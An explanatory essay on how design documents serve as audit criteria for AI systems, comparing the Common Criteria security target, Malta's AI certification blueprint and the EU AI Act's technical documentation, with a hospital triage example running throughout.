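# Design documents as the reference for AI system audits

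## What a design document is and how an audit uses it

A design document is a developer's own description of what a computer system is for, how it works, what can go wrong and where it should not be used. Several regulators now ask AI developers for one. It is called a blueprint in Malta's national certification scheme and technical documentation in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI.

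A regulator reads the design document to decide whether the system it describes is acceptable, and an auditor later checks whether the system the developer built matches the document. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes both uses for Malta's blueprint. Three of its six authors held senior posts at the Maltese regulator. The authority uses the blueprint to judge whether a system qualifies for certification and to make an initial assessment of its quality, and auditors then review the code against it.

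Suppose a hospital wants software that decides the order in which emergency patients see a doctor. One developer writes a design document that ranks patients by arrival time alone, and builds exactly that. An auditor who compares the code with the document will find nothing wrong, even though a patient having a heart attack will have to wait behind patients with sprained ankles who arrived earlier. A second developer's document ranks patients by the urgency of their symptoms. A regulator would approve this design, but a programmer sorts the list the wrong way round and the least urgent patients go first. Someone has to examine the software to find that mistake, because it isn't in the document.

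In practice, some systems faithfully implement bad designs. *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, gives an example from the European rules on electronic signatures. Governments encouraged people to sign documents such as tax returns with a smartcard, and laboratories evaluated the cards. But the user has no trustworthy way to see what the card is about to sign, a problem the designers left out of scope because it was too hard. A virus on the user's computer can send the card a different document, and the card will produce a perfectly secure signature on it.

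### Audits and their criteria

*Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) defines an audit as a structured process for assessing how far an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles, regulations and norms. The entity can be a person, part of an organisation or a technical system. An audit differs from general criticism because it has a "predefined baseline". The auditor checks whether the system meets particular statements fixed beforehand, called the audit criteria. Some criteria come from laws and standards. Where a scheme relies on a design document, many others come from the developer, because the auditor can check the system against each claim in the document.

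Those claims need to be specific enough to test. An auditor can immediately test the claim that "the system puts every patient with chest pain in the top category", but not the claim that "the system treats patients fairly". Mökander and colleagues, commenting on the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, put the translation of vague concepts into verifiable criteria near the top of their list of needed changes. The developer also writes part of the standard it is audited against, and can easily keep every promise by promising very little. The audit is therefore only as useful as the regulator's earlier review of the document.

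Engineers call the auditor's question verification (does the system match its description?) and the regulator's question validation (is the described system the right one for the need?). The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, makes nearly the same distinction. Common Criteria (2022) calls protective measures "correct" if they do what their makers claim, and "sufficient" if they would counter the threats, assuming they work as claimed. The buyer is paying for a product that counters the threats, and neither property guarantees that without the other.

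This does not match validation exactly, though, because an evaluator judges sufficiency against the threats listed in the document. The argument does not help a buyer who faces other threats, so the standard tells buyers to check whether the security problem in the document matches their own.

On a large system, verification needs some way of getting from sentences to software. A traceability register is a table that links each statement in the design document to the code that carries it out and the test that confirms it. For the hospital software it might begin like this:

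| Statement in the document | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with chest pain go into the top category | Urgency rules, lines 40–52 | 200 invented cases with chest pain, all of which must land in the top category |
| The most urgent patient appears first | Sorting function | Mixed lists of patients, compared with the correct order |
| The software deletes patients' names on discharge | None | None |

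The empty cells in the last row show that nobody implemented that promise. An auditor can also start from the code and look for functions that appear in no row. Such a function does something the developer never disclosed.

Common Criteria documents contain tables similar to this one. Anderson describes tables that show which security objectives control each threat and, in the other direction, which threats and assumptions make each objective necessary. These tables link parts of the documentation to each other, whereas a traceability register has to link the documentation to the correct version of the software. Patel (2026), a former Common Criteria evaluator, lists in *SoK* a recurring failure in which nobody can connect the version number to the software delivered for testing.

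### An older form: the security target

The Common Criteria grew out of American, Canadian and European schemes that governments merged in the 1990s, and more than thirty countries now recognise its certificates. Its design document is the security target. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains that the developer supplies this document and a private laboratory carries out the evaluation. In it, the developer identifies the part of the product under evaluation and lists what needs protection, the threats, the assumptions about the operating environment and the protective measures.

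The laboratory evaluates the security target before the product, checking whether it is consistent and whether its measures would suffice. A product cannot pass if its security target fails. According to CCUF, the scheme's users' forum, evaluators then repeat a sample of the developer's tests on the product, add their own tests and try to break in. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work before the certificate is issued.

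In Patel's example of the second step, a security target lists twelve cipher suites, which are the combinations of encryption methods that a device can use for a secure connection. The evaluator connects to the device and finds that it offers only nine. Patel thinks such mismatches usually happen because writers copy the security target from an earlier product, or work from specification sheets without looking at the version that ships, and that deceit is rarely the cause.

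The developer often then amends the security target and leaves the device unchanged. Similarly, when a new flaw is found after certification, the Common Criteria allows the developer to repair the product or rewrite the security target so that the flaw falls outside the evaluation. Either way, the old result can lapse. Since rewriting a document is usually quicker than changing a product, a regulator who relies on design documents has to reread them whenever they change.

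Critics have attacked the scheme for most of its existence. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security research and training organisation, said of the evaluations, "You are testing the paperwork." Of 186 certified products on a list from that time, 181 were at the four lowest of seven assurance levels. At those levels, the article reported, evaluators examined the development process and the documents but did not have to examine the software. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, objected that even the higher levels required only that the code closely match its specification, not that evaluators search it for bugs. He also said that vendors who disliked one evaluator's demands were switching to another.

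Paller's charge goes too far as a description of evaluations today. Patel's evaluators feed devices deliberately broken security certificates and record the network traffic to see whether the device refuses them for the right reason. The complaint about who writes the criteria and who pays has held up better. Anderson reports that vendors draft requirements around what they can do easily, for instance by submitting the code that starts a device and leaving out most of its operating system. Anderson's earlier chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* (2008) contrasts this with the independent verification and validation that NASA adopted for manned space flight, in which a competitor of the company that built the system checks it and is paid based on the number of bugs it finds. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory.

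*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) matched 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with the US database of known vulnerabilities and found at least one vulnerability for 362 of them. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. That figure alone does not show that the scheme is failing, because there is no comparison with uncertified products and no laboratory can find every unknown flaw.

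The comparison between assurance levels seems more useful. Products at higher levels had less severe flaws on average, with a rank correlation of −0.28 (0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one), but they did not clearly have fewer flaws (−0.02). The comparison leaves out smartcards, whose makers seldom report to that database, and it cannot show that the evaluations caused the difference. Janovsky and colleagues also read 25 official updates to certificates of products with known flaws. In several, the flaw was dismissed as outside the evaluated part of the product, based on an analysis that the public cannot see.

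The scheme's defenders conceded part of this. Audrey Dale, who ran the American branch in 2007, called the slowness of evaluations "a huge problem" and pointed to a rule that lets laboratories re-examine only the changes in a new release. Shapiro considered the scheme sound in principle and mainly demanded published evidence that outsiders could check. Authorities can also act on a flaw once they know of it. After researchers found EUCLEAK, an attack that extracts secret signing keys from security chips, some products certified by the German authority had to be recertified with updated software, as heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported.

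Another defence is that people read too much into a certificate. Patel points out that it covers one version of a product in one configuration and does not promise that the product is free of vulnerabilities. The current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), opens with a warning that irrelevant properties or unsuitable methods can produce "meaningless evaluation results". This defence is reasonable, but it does little to help a buyer who sees only the word "certified".

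Reform has been a better answer. The American authorities dropped the assurance levels and now hold every product in a category to the same published requirements, so a vendor can no longer pick its own criteria. Since 2015, companies have drafted these shared requirements together, with advice from governments and academics. Anderson argues that, outside Europe, vendors have captured the process. He gives the example of the certified fax machine, which does not encrypt faxes and only does what an ordinary fax machine should.

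### Learned models and ordinary code

These practices developed for ordinary software, where a programmer writes the rules for the product's behaviour in code. If the software puts patients with chest pain first, a line of code makes it do so, and an auditor can find and read that line.

A learned model gets its behaviour from training. The developer collects examples, say the records of 100,000 past patients and the urgency that doctors assigned to each. A training program then adjusts a large set of numbers, w, until the model's answers come close to the doctors'. The finished model computes y = f(x, w), where x is a new patient's record and y is the urgency. The programmer writes f, but training produces w. Most of f is multiplication and addition, and much the same f could be used to sort photographs of dogs. An auditor who reads all the source code will therefore understand f and the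 training procedure but will not know which patients the model puts first, because that depends on w.

Ellul and colleagues describe a program that classifies dogs by breed. Its code contains no bugs, but it has no step for checking that the picture shows a dog, so it may assign a breed to a cat. They attribute such behaviour to too little training, unbalanced data or a model too simple for the task. Tools that analyse code without running it can support claims about how well the programmer implemented the method. Ellul and colleagues think such analysis is likely to be intractable for the behaviour that emerges after training, because there are too many possible states.

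In the hospital's traceability register, the row on chest pain would now point to a file of perhaps several million numbers, and so would every other row about the model's judgement. The code column no longer helps the auditor tell one claim from another, so the auditor has to rely more on the test column. The tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. If the model also keeps learning after release, a test it passed in March is weak evidence about the model running in June.

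## Malta's blueprint: the rules of a national certification scheme

Malta wrote its certification scheme for blockchain and later extended it to AI. Under a 2018 law, the Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act, the owner of a blockchain system could apply for a certificate from a new regulator, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority. In October 2019 the authority published draft rules for AI, mainly in its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019), and called the result the world's first national AI certification programme. According to Malta CEOs, a business news site, a 2020 legal notice widened the scheme again to cover software in any sector where a failure could cause deaths or serious damage.

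The 2019 texts are consultation drafts. They are probably close to the rules the authority applied, because Ellul and colleagues still referred readers to them for the details in their 2021 paper. But the paper and the drafts differ on how often audits take place and what happens when a system changes.

### From application to certificate

The draft guidelines define AI broadly. To qualify, software must have logic based on data sets and do at least one of four things, such as predicting results for new inputs. The qualifying techniques range from deep learning to expert systems, which apply rules from human specialists.

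In the first stage, the applicant sends the authority an application form, the blueprint, a business model, part of the fee, and questionnaires about the people who own and run the company. Officials check whether those people are of good repute and whether the system is fit for its declared purpose. If the officials are satisfied, they issue a letter of intent, which can list problems the applicant must fix before getting a certificate.

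The applicant then hires a systems auditor from the authority's register. The auditor must be independent of the system and its operator, and cannot start until the authority agrees that the auditor is competent to examine this system. The report is due within three months of that approval. The authority reads it, checks whether the applicant has dealt with the problems in the letter of intent, and decides whether to certify the system. A certificate lasts two years, and the owner must display it where users can see it.

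According to Ellul and colleagues, the auditor examines the software mainly through a code review and follows ISAE 3000, an international standard for giving assurance on matters other than financial accounts. The standard contains nothing specific to software or AI, so the authority wrote its own list of objectives for the auditor to cover.

The applicant hires the auditor on a commercial basis, according to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *System Auditors* page. Critics of the Common Criteria objected to a similar arrangement. The Maltese authority can reject an auditor for a particular job, but an auditor who wants more work still has a reason not to be the strictest on the register.

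### The eight headings

The draft guidelines divide the blueprint into eight headings and give typical questions for each.

| Heading | Questions the applicant should answer |
|---|---|
| Purposes | What social or business need does the system address? What benefits should it bring? |
| Qualities | Which characteristics let it achieve its purposes? How does it fit Malta's ethical AI framework? |
| Aspects | Which parts does the certificate cover? What is their technical design, and what protects them from attack? |
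| Features | What data go in, how large is the training set and which algorithms does the system use? How does it connect to other systems, meet legal duties and let an administrator intervene? |
| Attributes | Is the code open or closed? What constraints can someone set, and what happens if a solution breaks them? How do people reach the network, and how do data move within the system? What kind of training data is there, and who collects and checks it? |
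| Failure modes | Can the system detect inaccurate behaviour and stop? How does it react to unexpected circumstances and report critical problems to users? Can it predict problems? |
| Verification | How accurate are the results, if anyone can compute this? How will the developer test the system and verify its results? |
| Limitations | Does it have inherent limits, such as on scaling or performance? Is there a reason why an administrator cannot intervene? |

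The division is a little untidy, since the size of the training set belongs under features and its type under attributes for no obvious reason. But the questions on failure modes are useful. The developer of the hospital software would have to explain whether it guesses, refuses to answer or calls a nurse when a patient's record arrives without a heart rate.

Under the verification heading, developers are asked for an accuracy figure, but no minimum is set. A developer who honestly reports that the model's output matches doctors' judgment 70% of the time has answered the question, and officials have to decide whether that is good enough for an emergency ward. The examples under limitations are about scaling and performance. A developer could also list the kinds of patient for whom the model is unreliable, but no question covers that directly.

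Ellul and colleagues report that, for an AI system, the applicant must also name the AI techniques used, justify seeking certification and explain how it manages the risks of those techniques, for instance by keeping discriminatory bias out of the training data. The applicant must also address Malta's ethical framework, which rests on human autonomy, fairness, prevention of harm and explicability. The framework proposes 63 controls for testing these principles, and the applicant must justify in the blueprint any that it leaves out.

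Some of this has to reach the system's direct users in non-technical English. They should learn what the system does, how it respects the ethical framework, how far it can prevent bias and how accurate the developer expects it to be. For example, a nurse who knows about the 70% can at least treat the ranking with suspicion.

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI-ITA Nomenclature* (2019), another of the drafts, adds a way to describe the system's construction in four stages: data collection, processing, the "AI engine" and the application that people use. The applicant describes the engine in the most detail, and every blueprint must cover the source data and the algorithm. For the hospital, these stages would be the old patient records, the cleaning and labelling of those records, the trained model with its surrounding code, and the nurse's screen. If the doctors who labelled the records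 had routinely underrated heart attacks in women, an auditor who looked only at the engine would miss the error, because it came from the labels.

### Linking the blueprint to the code

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI-ITA Systems Audit Control Objectives* (2019) lists 65 objectives for the auditor to work through. The first requires a traceability register linking the blueprint and the code, with evidence that the code "is tested to confirm it reflects the stated Blueprint function". The developer also has to update the register whenever the functions or the blueprint change.

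As worded, the objective starts from the blueprint and does not require the developer to list code that the blueprint doesn't mention. An auditor who wants to find undisclosed functions has to do more than the objective requires.

The next three objectives cover the ethical framework, the administrator's power to intervene and the system's log. Most of the others cover ordinary information security and management, such as passwords, backups, staff training and the disposal of confidential data. A few concern AI, including one on the quality and source of the data and another on adverse effects on users and third parties. None sets a level of accuracy for a learned model.

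The objectives are broad, and the auditor may clarify them when settling the scope of the job. The developer can also ask the authority to drop or amend any that do not suit the system. This flexibility makes sense because the same list must cover both a chatbot and a trading program, but it means two competent auditors could test the same system quite differently. Ellul and colleagues acknowledge that the objectives define which behaviours to check but not how to check them. They describe this as an obstacle to automating the audits, though it seems just as much of a problem for human auditors.

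### Type 1 and Type 2 audits

A Type 1 audit examines whether the system is designed and built as described, usually before launch. A Type 2 audit also covers a period of live operation. In the hospital, a Type 1 auditor would read the sorting function and check the tests. A Type 2 auditor would also read several months of logs to see whether the safeguards worked when real patients arrived.

Under the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's 2019 draft, a system that has been live for less than six months starts with a Type 1 audit. A Type 2 audit follows about six months after launch (after six months in the draft's text, but within six months in its timetable) and is repeated every year. A system that has already run for six months goes straight to Type 2. The 2021 paper instead describes a follow-up audit after every material change and at renewal every two years. If a model deteriorated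 a month after its audit, it might go without independent review for eleven months under the draft, or for almost two years under the paper's scheme if the developer reported no change.

The draft counts a change as material if it alters the software, algorithms, data or training sets on which the auditor gave assurance. Changes to users' rights, the administrator's powers or certain people in charge also count. The owner must get approval before replacing the administrator or a major shareholder. For changed software, the owner only has to notify the authority within thirty days, provided the auditor confirms that the last opinion still holds and the administrator confirms the original declaration. Without both confirmations, the change should not go ahead. The draft therefore requires only a limited confirmation for changed software, whereas the paper describes a new audit.

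Neither version fits a model that keeps learning. Its training data change constantly, so on a literal reading every update is material and auditing would never end. The draft's definition of a material change mentions data and training sets, but its list of changes that must be reported mentions only software. A developer could read that as permission to retrain the model without telling anyone.

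### The harness, the log and the administrator

The scheme has three safeguards for the time between audits. One, the harness, is code that checks the running system's inputs and outputs against the boundaries declared in the blueprint. When an input or output falls outside them, the harness triggers the response the developer described under failure modes. It can also check the training data for contamination or bias before the model uses it.

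Suppose the hospital's blueprint allows ages from 0 to 120 and five categories of urgency. If a record arrives with an age of 430, the harness stops it and sends the patient to a nurse. Ellul and colleagues compare this to runtime verification, in which added code checks a program's behaviour as it runs. This is useful for a learned model because the boundaries hold whatever the model has learned.

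But a heart attack placed in category four is within these boundaries, and so is a cat that a dog classifier labels as a spaniel. To catch the heart attack, the developer would have to add a stricter rule, such as one that no patient with chest pain may be placed below category two. An auditor can read that rule in the code and test it, which is impossible with the model's millions of numbers. The harness is therefore probably the scheme's best way to check a learned model against a document, at least for promises that a programmer can write as rules. A promise to treat men and women equally well is harder to check this way, because no single patient's result breaks it.

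The developer can leave out the harness if it is unnecessary, infeasible or undesirable, but must then explain why in the blueprint, describe the risks and propose another way to contain them. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority warns that a harness does not replace human checks.

The log, which the scheme calls a forensic node, records in real time the inputs, outputs and any data that could help explain a result. The 2019 objectives require the developer to host it in Malta and keep it available around the clock. Investigators can use it after an accident, and a Type 2 auditor needs it to see how the system behaved. In a hospital, the log would also be a second store of sensitive medical records that would need protection.

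Finally, the system must always have a technical administrator, either an employee or a contractor, who is registered with the authority. The administrator must be able to intervene if the system causes a user material loss or seriously breaks the law. Ellul and colleagues give the example of a system that learns as it runs and begins to discriminate, so the administrator stops it and restores an older model. This is only possible if the developer has kept copies of older models, so the rule also affects how the system must be designed.

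The authority allows exceptions here too. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2018), which dealt with blockchain, had already conceded that some systems cannot give an administrator this power. Under the 2019 draft, the authority may still certify such a system, but the certificate must state that the power is missing, and the owner must disclose this in the terms of service.

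### When the English and the code disagree

If the English description and the code conflict, the English prevails. The draft guidelines apply this rule to what the owner tells users. Ellul and colleagues, who attribute the rule to the 2018 Act, describe it as covering the blueprint's description of the system.

The rule is easiest to understand for a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically. If the description allows refund requests for thirty days but the code accepts them for only twenty, a customer who asks on day 25 is entitled to the refund. The program would still reject the request, but the description prevails in a dispute, so the customer can rely on it without being able to read code.

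The rule gives much less protection against a learned model. If a hospital promises that "every patient with chest pain goes into the top category", a single patient can show that it has broken the promise. But an "expected accuracy" of 92% allows for eight wrong answers in a hundred, so a patient who received one of them can't show that it conflicts with the description. The rule also gives developers a reason to describe their systems vaguely, since any definite statement in the English text can be held against them.

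### Why the scheme is voluntary

Ellul and colleagues argue that a government should regulate activities rather than technologies. Nobody needs an official certificate for a program that recommends films to one person, or for one that saves energy by learning when a household sleeps. A law covering all AI would also need a definition of AI, which might include one developer and exclude another doing the same job. Ellul and colleagues cite the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which bans discrimination in lending whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision.

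Under the proposal, certification is voluntary by default, but a sector's regulator can make it compulsory. For example, a transport authority might require it for driverless cars. Each sector's regulator knows the risks in its field, and a single technology regulator provides all of them with scarce technical expertise. Malta's financial regulator had used this power by 2019, when The Malta Independent's *BDO Malta granted Systems Auditor licence by the MDIA* (2019) reported that companies applying for a licence under the country's cryptocurrency law had to undergo a systems audit.

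One objection is that few developers will volunteer. An audit costs money, and a developer with a weak system can only lose by having one. The customers who most need a warning will then find no certificate, and may not know that certification exists. The proposal relies on sector regulators to close this gap, but some activities have no such regulator. Ellul and colleagues give the example of social media recommendations, which may look harmless but still affect a whole society, and say they do not know who should decide in such cases.

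The film recommender is a good argument against certifying everything, but it does not show that certification should be voluntary for systems that can hurt people. The paper accepts that a financial or health regulator may struggle to check whether software obeys its rules. If so, a compulsory audit seems justified wherever such a regulator depends on software it cannot inspect, which now includes a good deal of banking and medicine.

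### How many systems were certified

It is unclear how many systems were certified and how many of those used AI. The authority's pages on its auditors and its recognitions give no count, but that doesn't prove that there were none. Ellul and colleagues, writing eighteen months after the AI drafts came out, do not name a certified AI system.

The example closest to AI in the paper is Malta's COVID-19 tracing app. The national health authority required the app to undergo one of the scheme's systems audits, which shows that a regulator outside finance was willing to use the power to require them. The paper does not report what the auditor examined or found, or whether the app used AI at all, so the case is not evidence that the blueprint helped anyone find a fault.

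The drop in registered auditors suggests that demand was low. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *MDIA certifies its fifth Systems Auditor* announced a fifth auditor, but in June 2026 the authority's register listed only one, RNG Labs International. Firms may have left for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a decline in cryptocurrency business, but they are unlikely to have let a profitable registration lapse. Having only one registered auditor also leaves applicants with no choice, and the authority can't easily turn that auditor down.

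### What became of the scheme

In 2021 the authority launched a sandbox, a supervised programme that gives a developer up to two years to make a system meet the objectives, with an independent assessment after each phase. BDO Malta's *The MDIA Launches a Technology Assurance Sandbox* described it as a gradual way to reach full certification. The authority also consulted on a stricter "enhanced" audit, which CSB Group, a Maltese services firm, described as obligatory for safety-critical systems.

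In December 2023 the Malta Digital Innovation Authority brought its offerings together in the *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* (2023). The framework has four levels: a self-assessment, the sandbox, a review by a technical expert and a full audit under ISAE 3000. Only the full audit leads to a certificate, which now lasts one year. The framework is still voluntary unless another authority requires it. The *TARF Administrative Fee Guidelines* (2023), also from the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, set the fee for 2023 and 2024 at zero.

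The framework expressly replaces the old audit for blockchain systems. Its list of replacements does not include the AI certificate, but AI is one of the five fields it covers. In November 2026, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Recognitions* page listed the new framework and the sandbox but not the original certification. The framework seems to have absorbed the 2019 AI scheme without a formal announcement.

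Several of the scheme's distinctive parts are gone or weaker. A technical administrator is now required only if the authority asks for one, and the enhanced auditor role no longer applies. A tamper-proof log remains compulsory for the three upper levels, unless the authority grants an exemption. New control objectives, which the authority publishes separately, replace the old 65.

The blueprint remains at those three levels, and the authority says that it "defines what the Recognition is issued for". Its new template has fourteen sections, and developers must now include test results, known issues and a list of outside software and services, all of which an auditor can use. But the template has no heading for failure modes, training data or accuracy. In the only section specific to AI, developers must state whether the system is high-risk under the EU AI Act and declare that the Act does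 not prohibit it.

The authority also supplies a sample blueprint for an imaginary digital health platform. Some of its claims are easy to test, such as loading the main functions in under two seconds and being available 99.9% of the time. Others are advertising that an auditor could not test, such as the claim that the patient portal "stands as a testament to the platform's commitment to patient empowerment". The passage on the AI function promises personalised health recommendations and warnings of potential health risks, but includes no figure for how often the warnings should be right.

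Vague wording matters more under this framework because a change is now material if it requires a revision of the blueprint. If the developer of the health platform retrained its model and the warnings got worse, the sentence about personalised recommendations would still be true, so the blueprint would not need revision. The developer would still have to report the change to the authority within thirty days, so officials might notice. If the blueprint stated an error rate, the deterioration would be a material change.

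In *Malta at the forefront of technology certification*, Kenneth Brincat, then the authority's new chief executive, told Camilleri Clarke that certification was not mandatory but that European policy might change this. The EU AI Act later imposed duties on high-risk systems, but it has its own conformity assessment, and a Maltese certificate does not replace it.

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority now has to enforce that law. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* page, a 2025 legal notice made it Malta's lead market surveillance authority under the Act, with powers it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Most duties for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

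## The EU AI Act's technical documentation for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, which came into force in 2024, requires technical documentation for most of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, whereas developers in Malta can mostly choose whether to write a blueprint. The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, has to write the documentation. The party that uses the system, such as a hospital, is called the deployer.

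Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include biometric identification, hiring, education, public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products, but only if EU law already requires an outside body to assess the product.

The provider must finish the documentation before selling the system or putting it into use, and must keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, which gives the text as amended in 2026, the documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. These cover risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and several other matters. A provider therefore can't pass just by setting low targets in the documentation and meeting them. But the requirements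 are general. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and leaves the provider to propose the figure.

### What the documentation must contain

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents in nine points, which the table below groups by subject.

| Subject | What the provider must supply | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended purpose, version, forms of sale, user interface, instructions, and the hardware and software the system works with | Whether the version on sale is the one described, and whether the instructions fit the purpose |
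| Design and techniques | Development steps, any pre-trained models from other firms, general logic, design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises, architecture, computing resources | Whether the parts exist and fit together as described |
| Data | Origin and scope of the training data, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them | Whether the data sets match their description |
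| Testing | Procedures, test data, metrics, reasons for choosing those metrics, logs, signed and dated reports, security measures | Whether the same tests give the same results again |
| Oversight | Measures that help people supervise the system and interpret its outputs | Whether a user can understand an output and overrule it |
| Risks | Foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk to health, safety and rights, and the risk management system | Whether the provider overlooked a risk, and whether its safeguards work |
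| Limits | Expected accuracy overall and for specific groups, other limits on performance, specifications for input data | Whether the system reaches the stated accuracy for each group |
| Later changes | Changes planned in advance, changes already made, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale | Whether the current system is still the one that passed |

The provider must also list the technical standards it followed and attach its signed declaration that the system complies with the Act.

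The Act clearly improves on Malta's blueprint by requiring providers to report accuracy for specific groups. Suppose the triage software agrees with doctors on 92% of patients, and 70% of patients are men. If it agrees with doctors on 95% of the men, it agrees on only 85% of the women. A provider could answer Malta's question about accuracy with only the 92% figure.

Annex IV has no equivalent of Malta's traceability register. The provider must explain how the software components feed into each other, but not which code implements which statement in the documentation, so an assessor who needs that link has to ask for it.

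### Items to test and items to read

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, wrote a guide to the documentation during a pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements (AESIA, 2025). The guide is not binding. It predates the 2026 amendments, but those left Annex IV unchanged.

Much of the guide's advice helps an assessor repeat the provider's work. Each test report should include the date, the data and system versions, the results and a signature. The provider should also list every software library with its version number and record what percentage of the code the tests cover. For each data set, it should explain what the labels mean. For example, a column called AGE might hold a patient's present age or the age at which the patient caught a disease. If the assessor guessed wrong, even correctly run tests could be uninformative.

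The most useful addition to the documentation is a minimum acceptable value for each measure of accuracy and robustness. Annex IV requires providers to state an expected level of accuracy, but not a minimum. If the triage provider writes that the software must agree with doctors on at least 90% of patients in every age group, the system can fail an audit by falling below that level. The provider still chooses the number, however.

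Other items in the documentation are mainly for assessors to read rather than test. AESIA describes a system that decides who receives public aid. Its provider accepts slightly more false positives so that fewer families lose aid by mistake, and records this trade-off in the documentation. An assessor can measure both error rates, but no test can determine whether the provider struck the right balance between them, because that is a question of welfare policy.

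In another of the guide's examples, an insulin pump uses blood pressure, pulse and blood sugar but ignores blood oxygen because it is hard to measure accurately. An assessor would need medical knowledge to tell whether this choice is sensible or dangerous, and also to judge the provider's reasons for choosing its metrics and most of the risk analysis. A reader can find a gap in the list of risks only by thinking of a risk that the provider missed.

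Some of AESIA's advice will probably only add paperwork. Annex IV requires the provider's name, and under that heading AESIA asks for the roles and qualifications of the data scientists, engineers and other specialists who built the system. An assessor can learn something about the company from these details, but very little about what the system does.

### How the intended purpose fixes the provider's duties

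The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. The provider states this purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and much of the law then depends on it.

A system's purpose helps determine whether it is high-risk. A model that ranks emergency patients is high-risk, but much the same model might not be if the provider sold it for estimating how many nurses a ward will need. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task or does not materially influence a decision. The provider must then write down its reasons, which authorities can ask to see, but it does not have to prepare the full documentation.

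The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gave the provider's words more weight for products. A component now performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever the provider calls it.

The system's intended purpose also sets the standard for assessing it. Agreement with doctors on 90% of cases might be acceptable for sorting routine appointments but not in an emergency ward. A provider who limits the triage software to adults does not have to show that it works for children, but must still consider foreseeable misuse, such as a nurse entering a child's record on a busy night.

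A deployer who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider. If a hospital used the staffing model to rank patients, the hospital would have to write the technical documentation. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must help by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the hospital documenting a model it did not build and cannot inspect. This won't produce good documentation, though it may be a fair penalty for ignoring the terms.

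### Who carries out the assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act. The provider carries out some assessments itself, but others require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess conformity. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out most of the rules, and the 2026 regulation rewrote those for products.

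| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems that fully follow the EU's harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and public benefits | The provider |
| Products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, with the AI Act's requirements added |
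| Machinery, cars and aircraft | Nobody under the AI Act, because the laws on those products are to take over its requirements |

If a biometric system needs outside assessment and is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor assesses it instead of a notified body.

Annex VI describes the provider's own assessment, which the Act calls internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring are consistent with that documentation. Finally, it signs the declaration. Nobody outside the company has to review any of this first, and the provider may rely on tests from the development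 stage without running new ones on the finished system.

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page adds that the notified body must return for periodic audits and may test the system again during them. If the training data fall short of the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. This rule is valuable because the provider, unlike many developers under the Common Criteria, can't solve the problem by rewriting the document.

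The triage software may count as high-risk on two grounds, because emergency triage is a listed use and the software is probably also a medical device. Since the 2026 amendments, the provider in such a case follows the medical device procedure. For many devices that procedure involves a notified body, so the triage software may get an outside assessment that a hiring program would not.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, criticise this reliance on product law. Several product laws allow procedures in which nobody audits the quality management system, so an assessor could approve a product without looking at how the company monitors its model. A week after the article came out on 17 July 2026, the EU published an amending regulation that requires an assessment of the quality management system for these products too and applies the Annex VII rules on audits.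 This seems to answer most of the objection.

Another objection from Jacobs and colleagues still holds. Under the AI Act's product route, a product's AI is high-risk only if the product already needs outside assessment, and the older product laws took little account of the danger AI might add. They give the example of custom-made medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment. It can belong to the highest risk class for devices, because a mistake could kill the patient, and yet need no outside assessment, so the product route does not treat it as high-risk.

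### When assessors may see data, models and source code

A notified body first examines the technical documentation. When its task requires, it also gets full access, remotely if necessary, to the data sets the provider used for training, validation and testing. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests of its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

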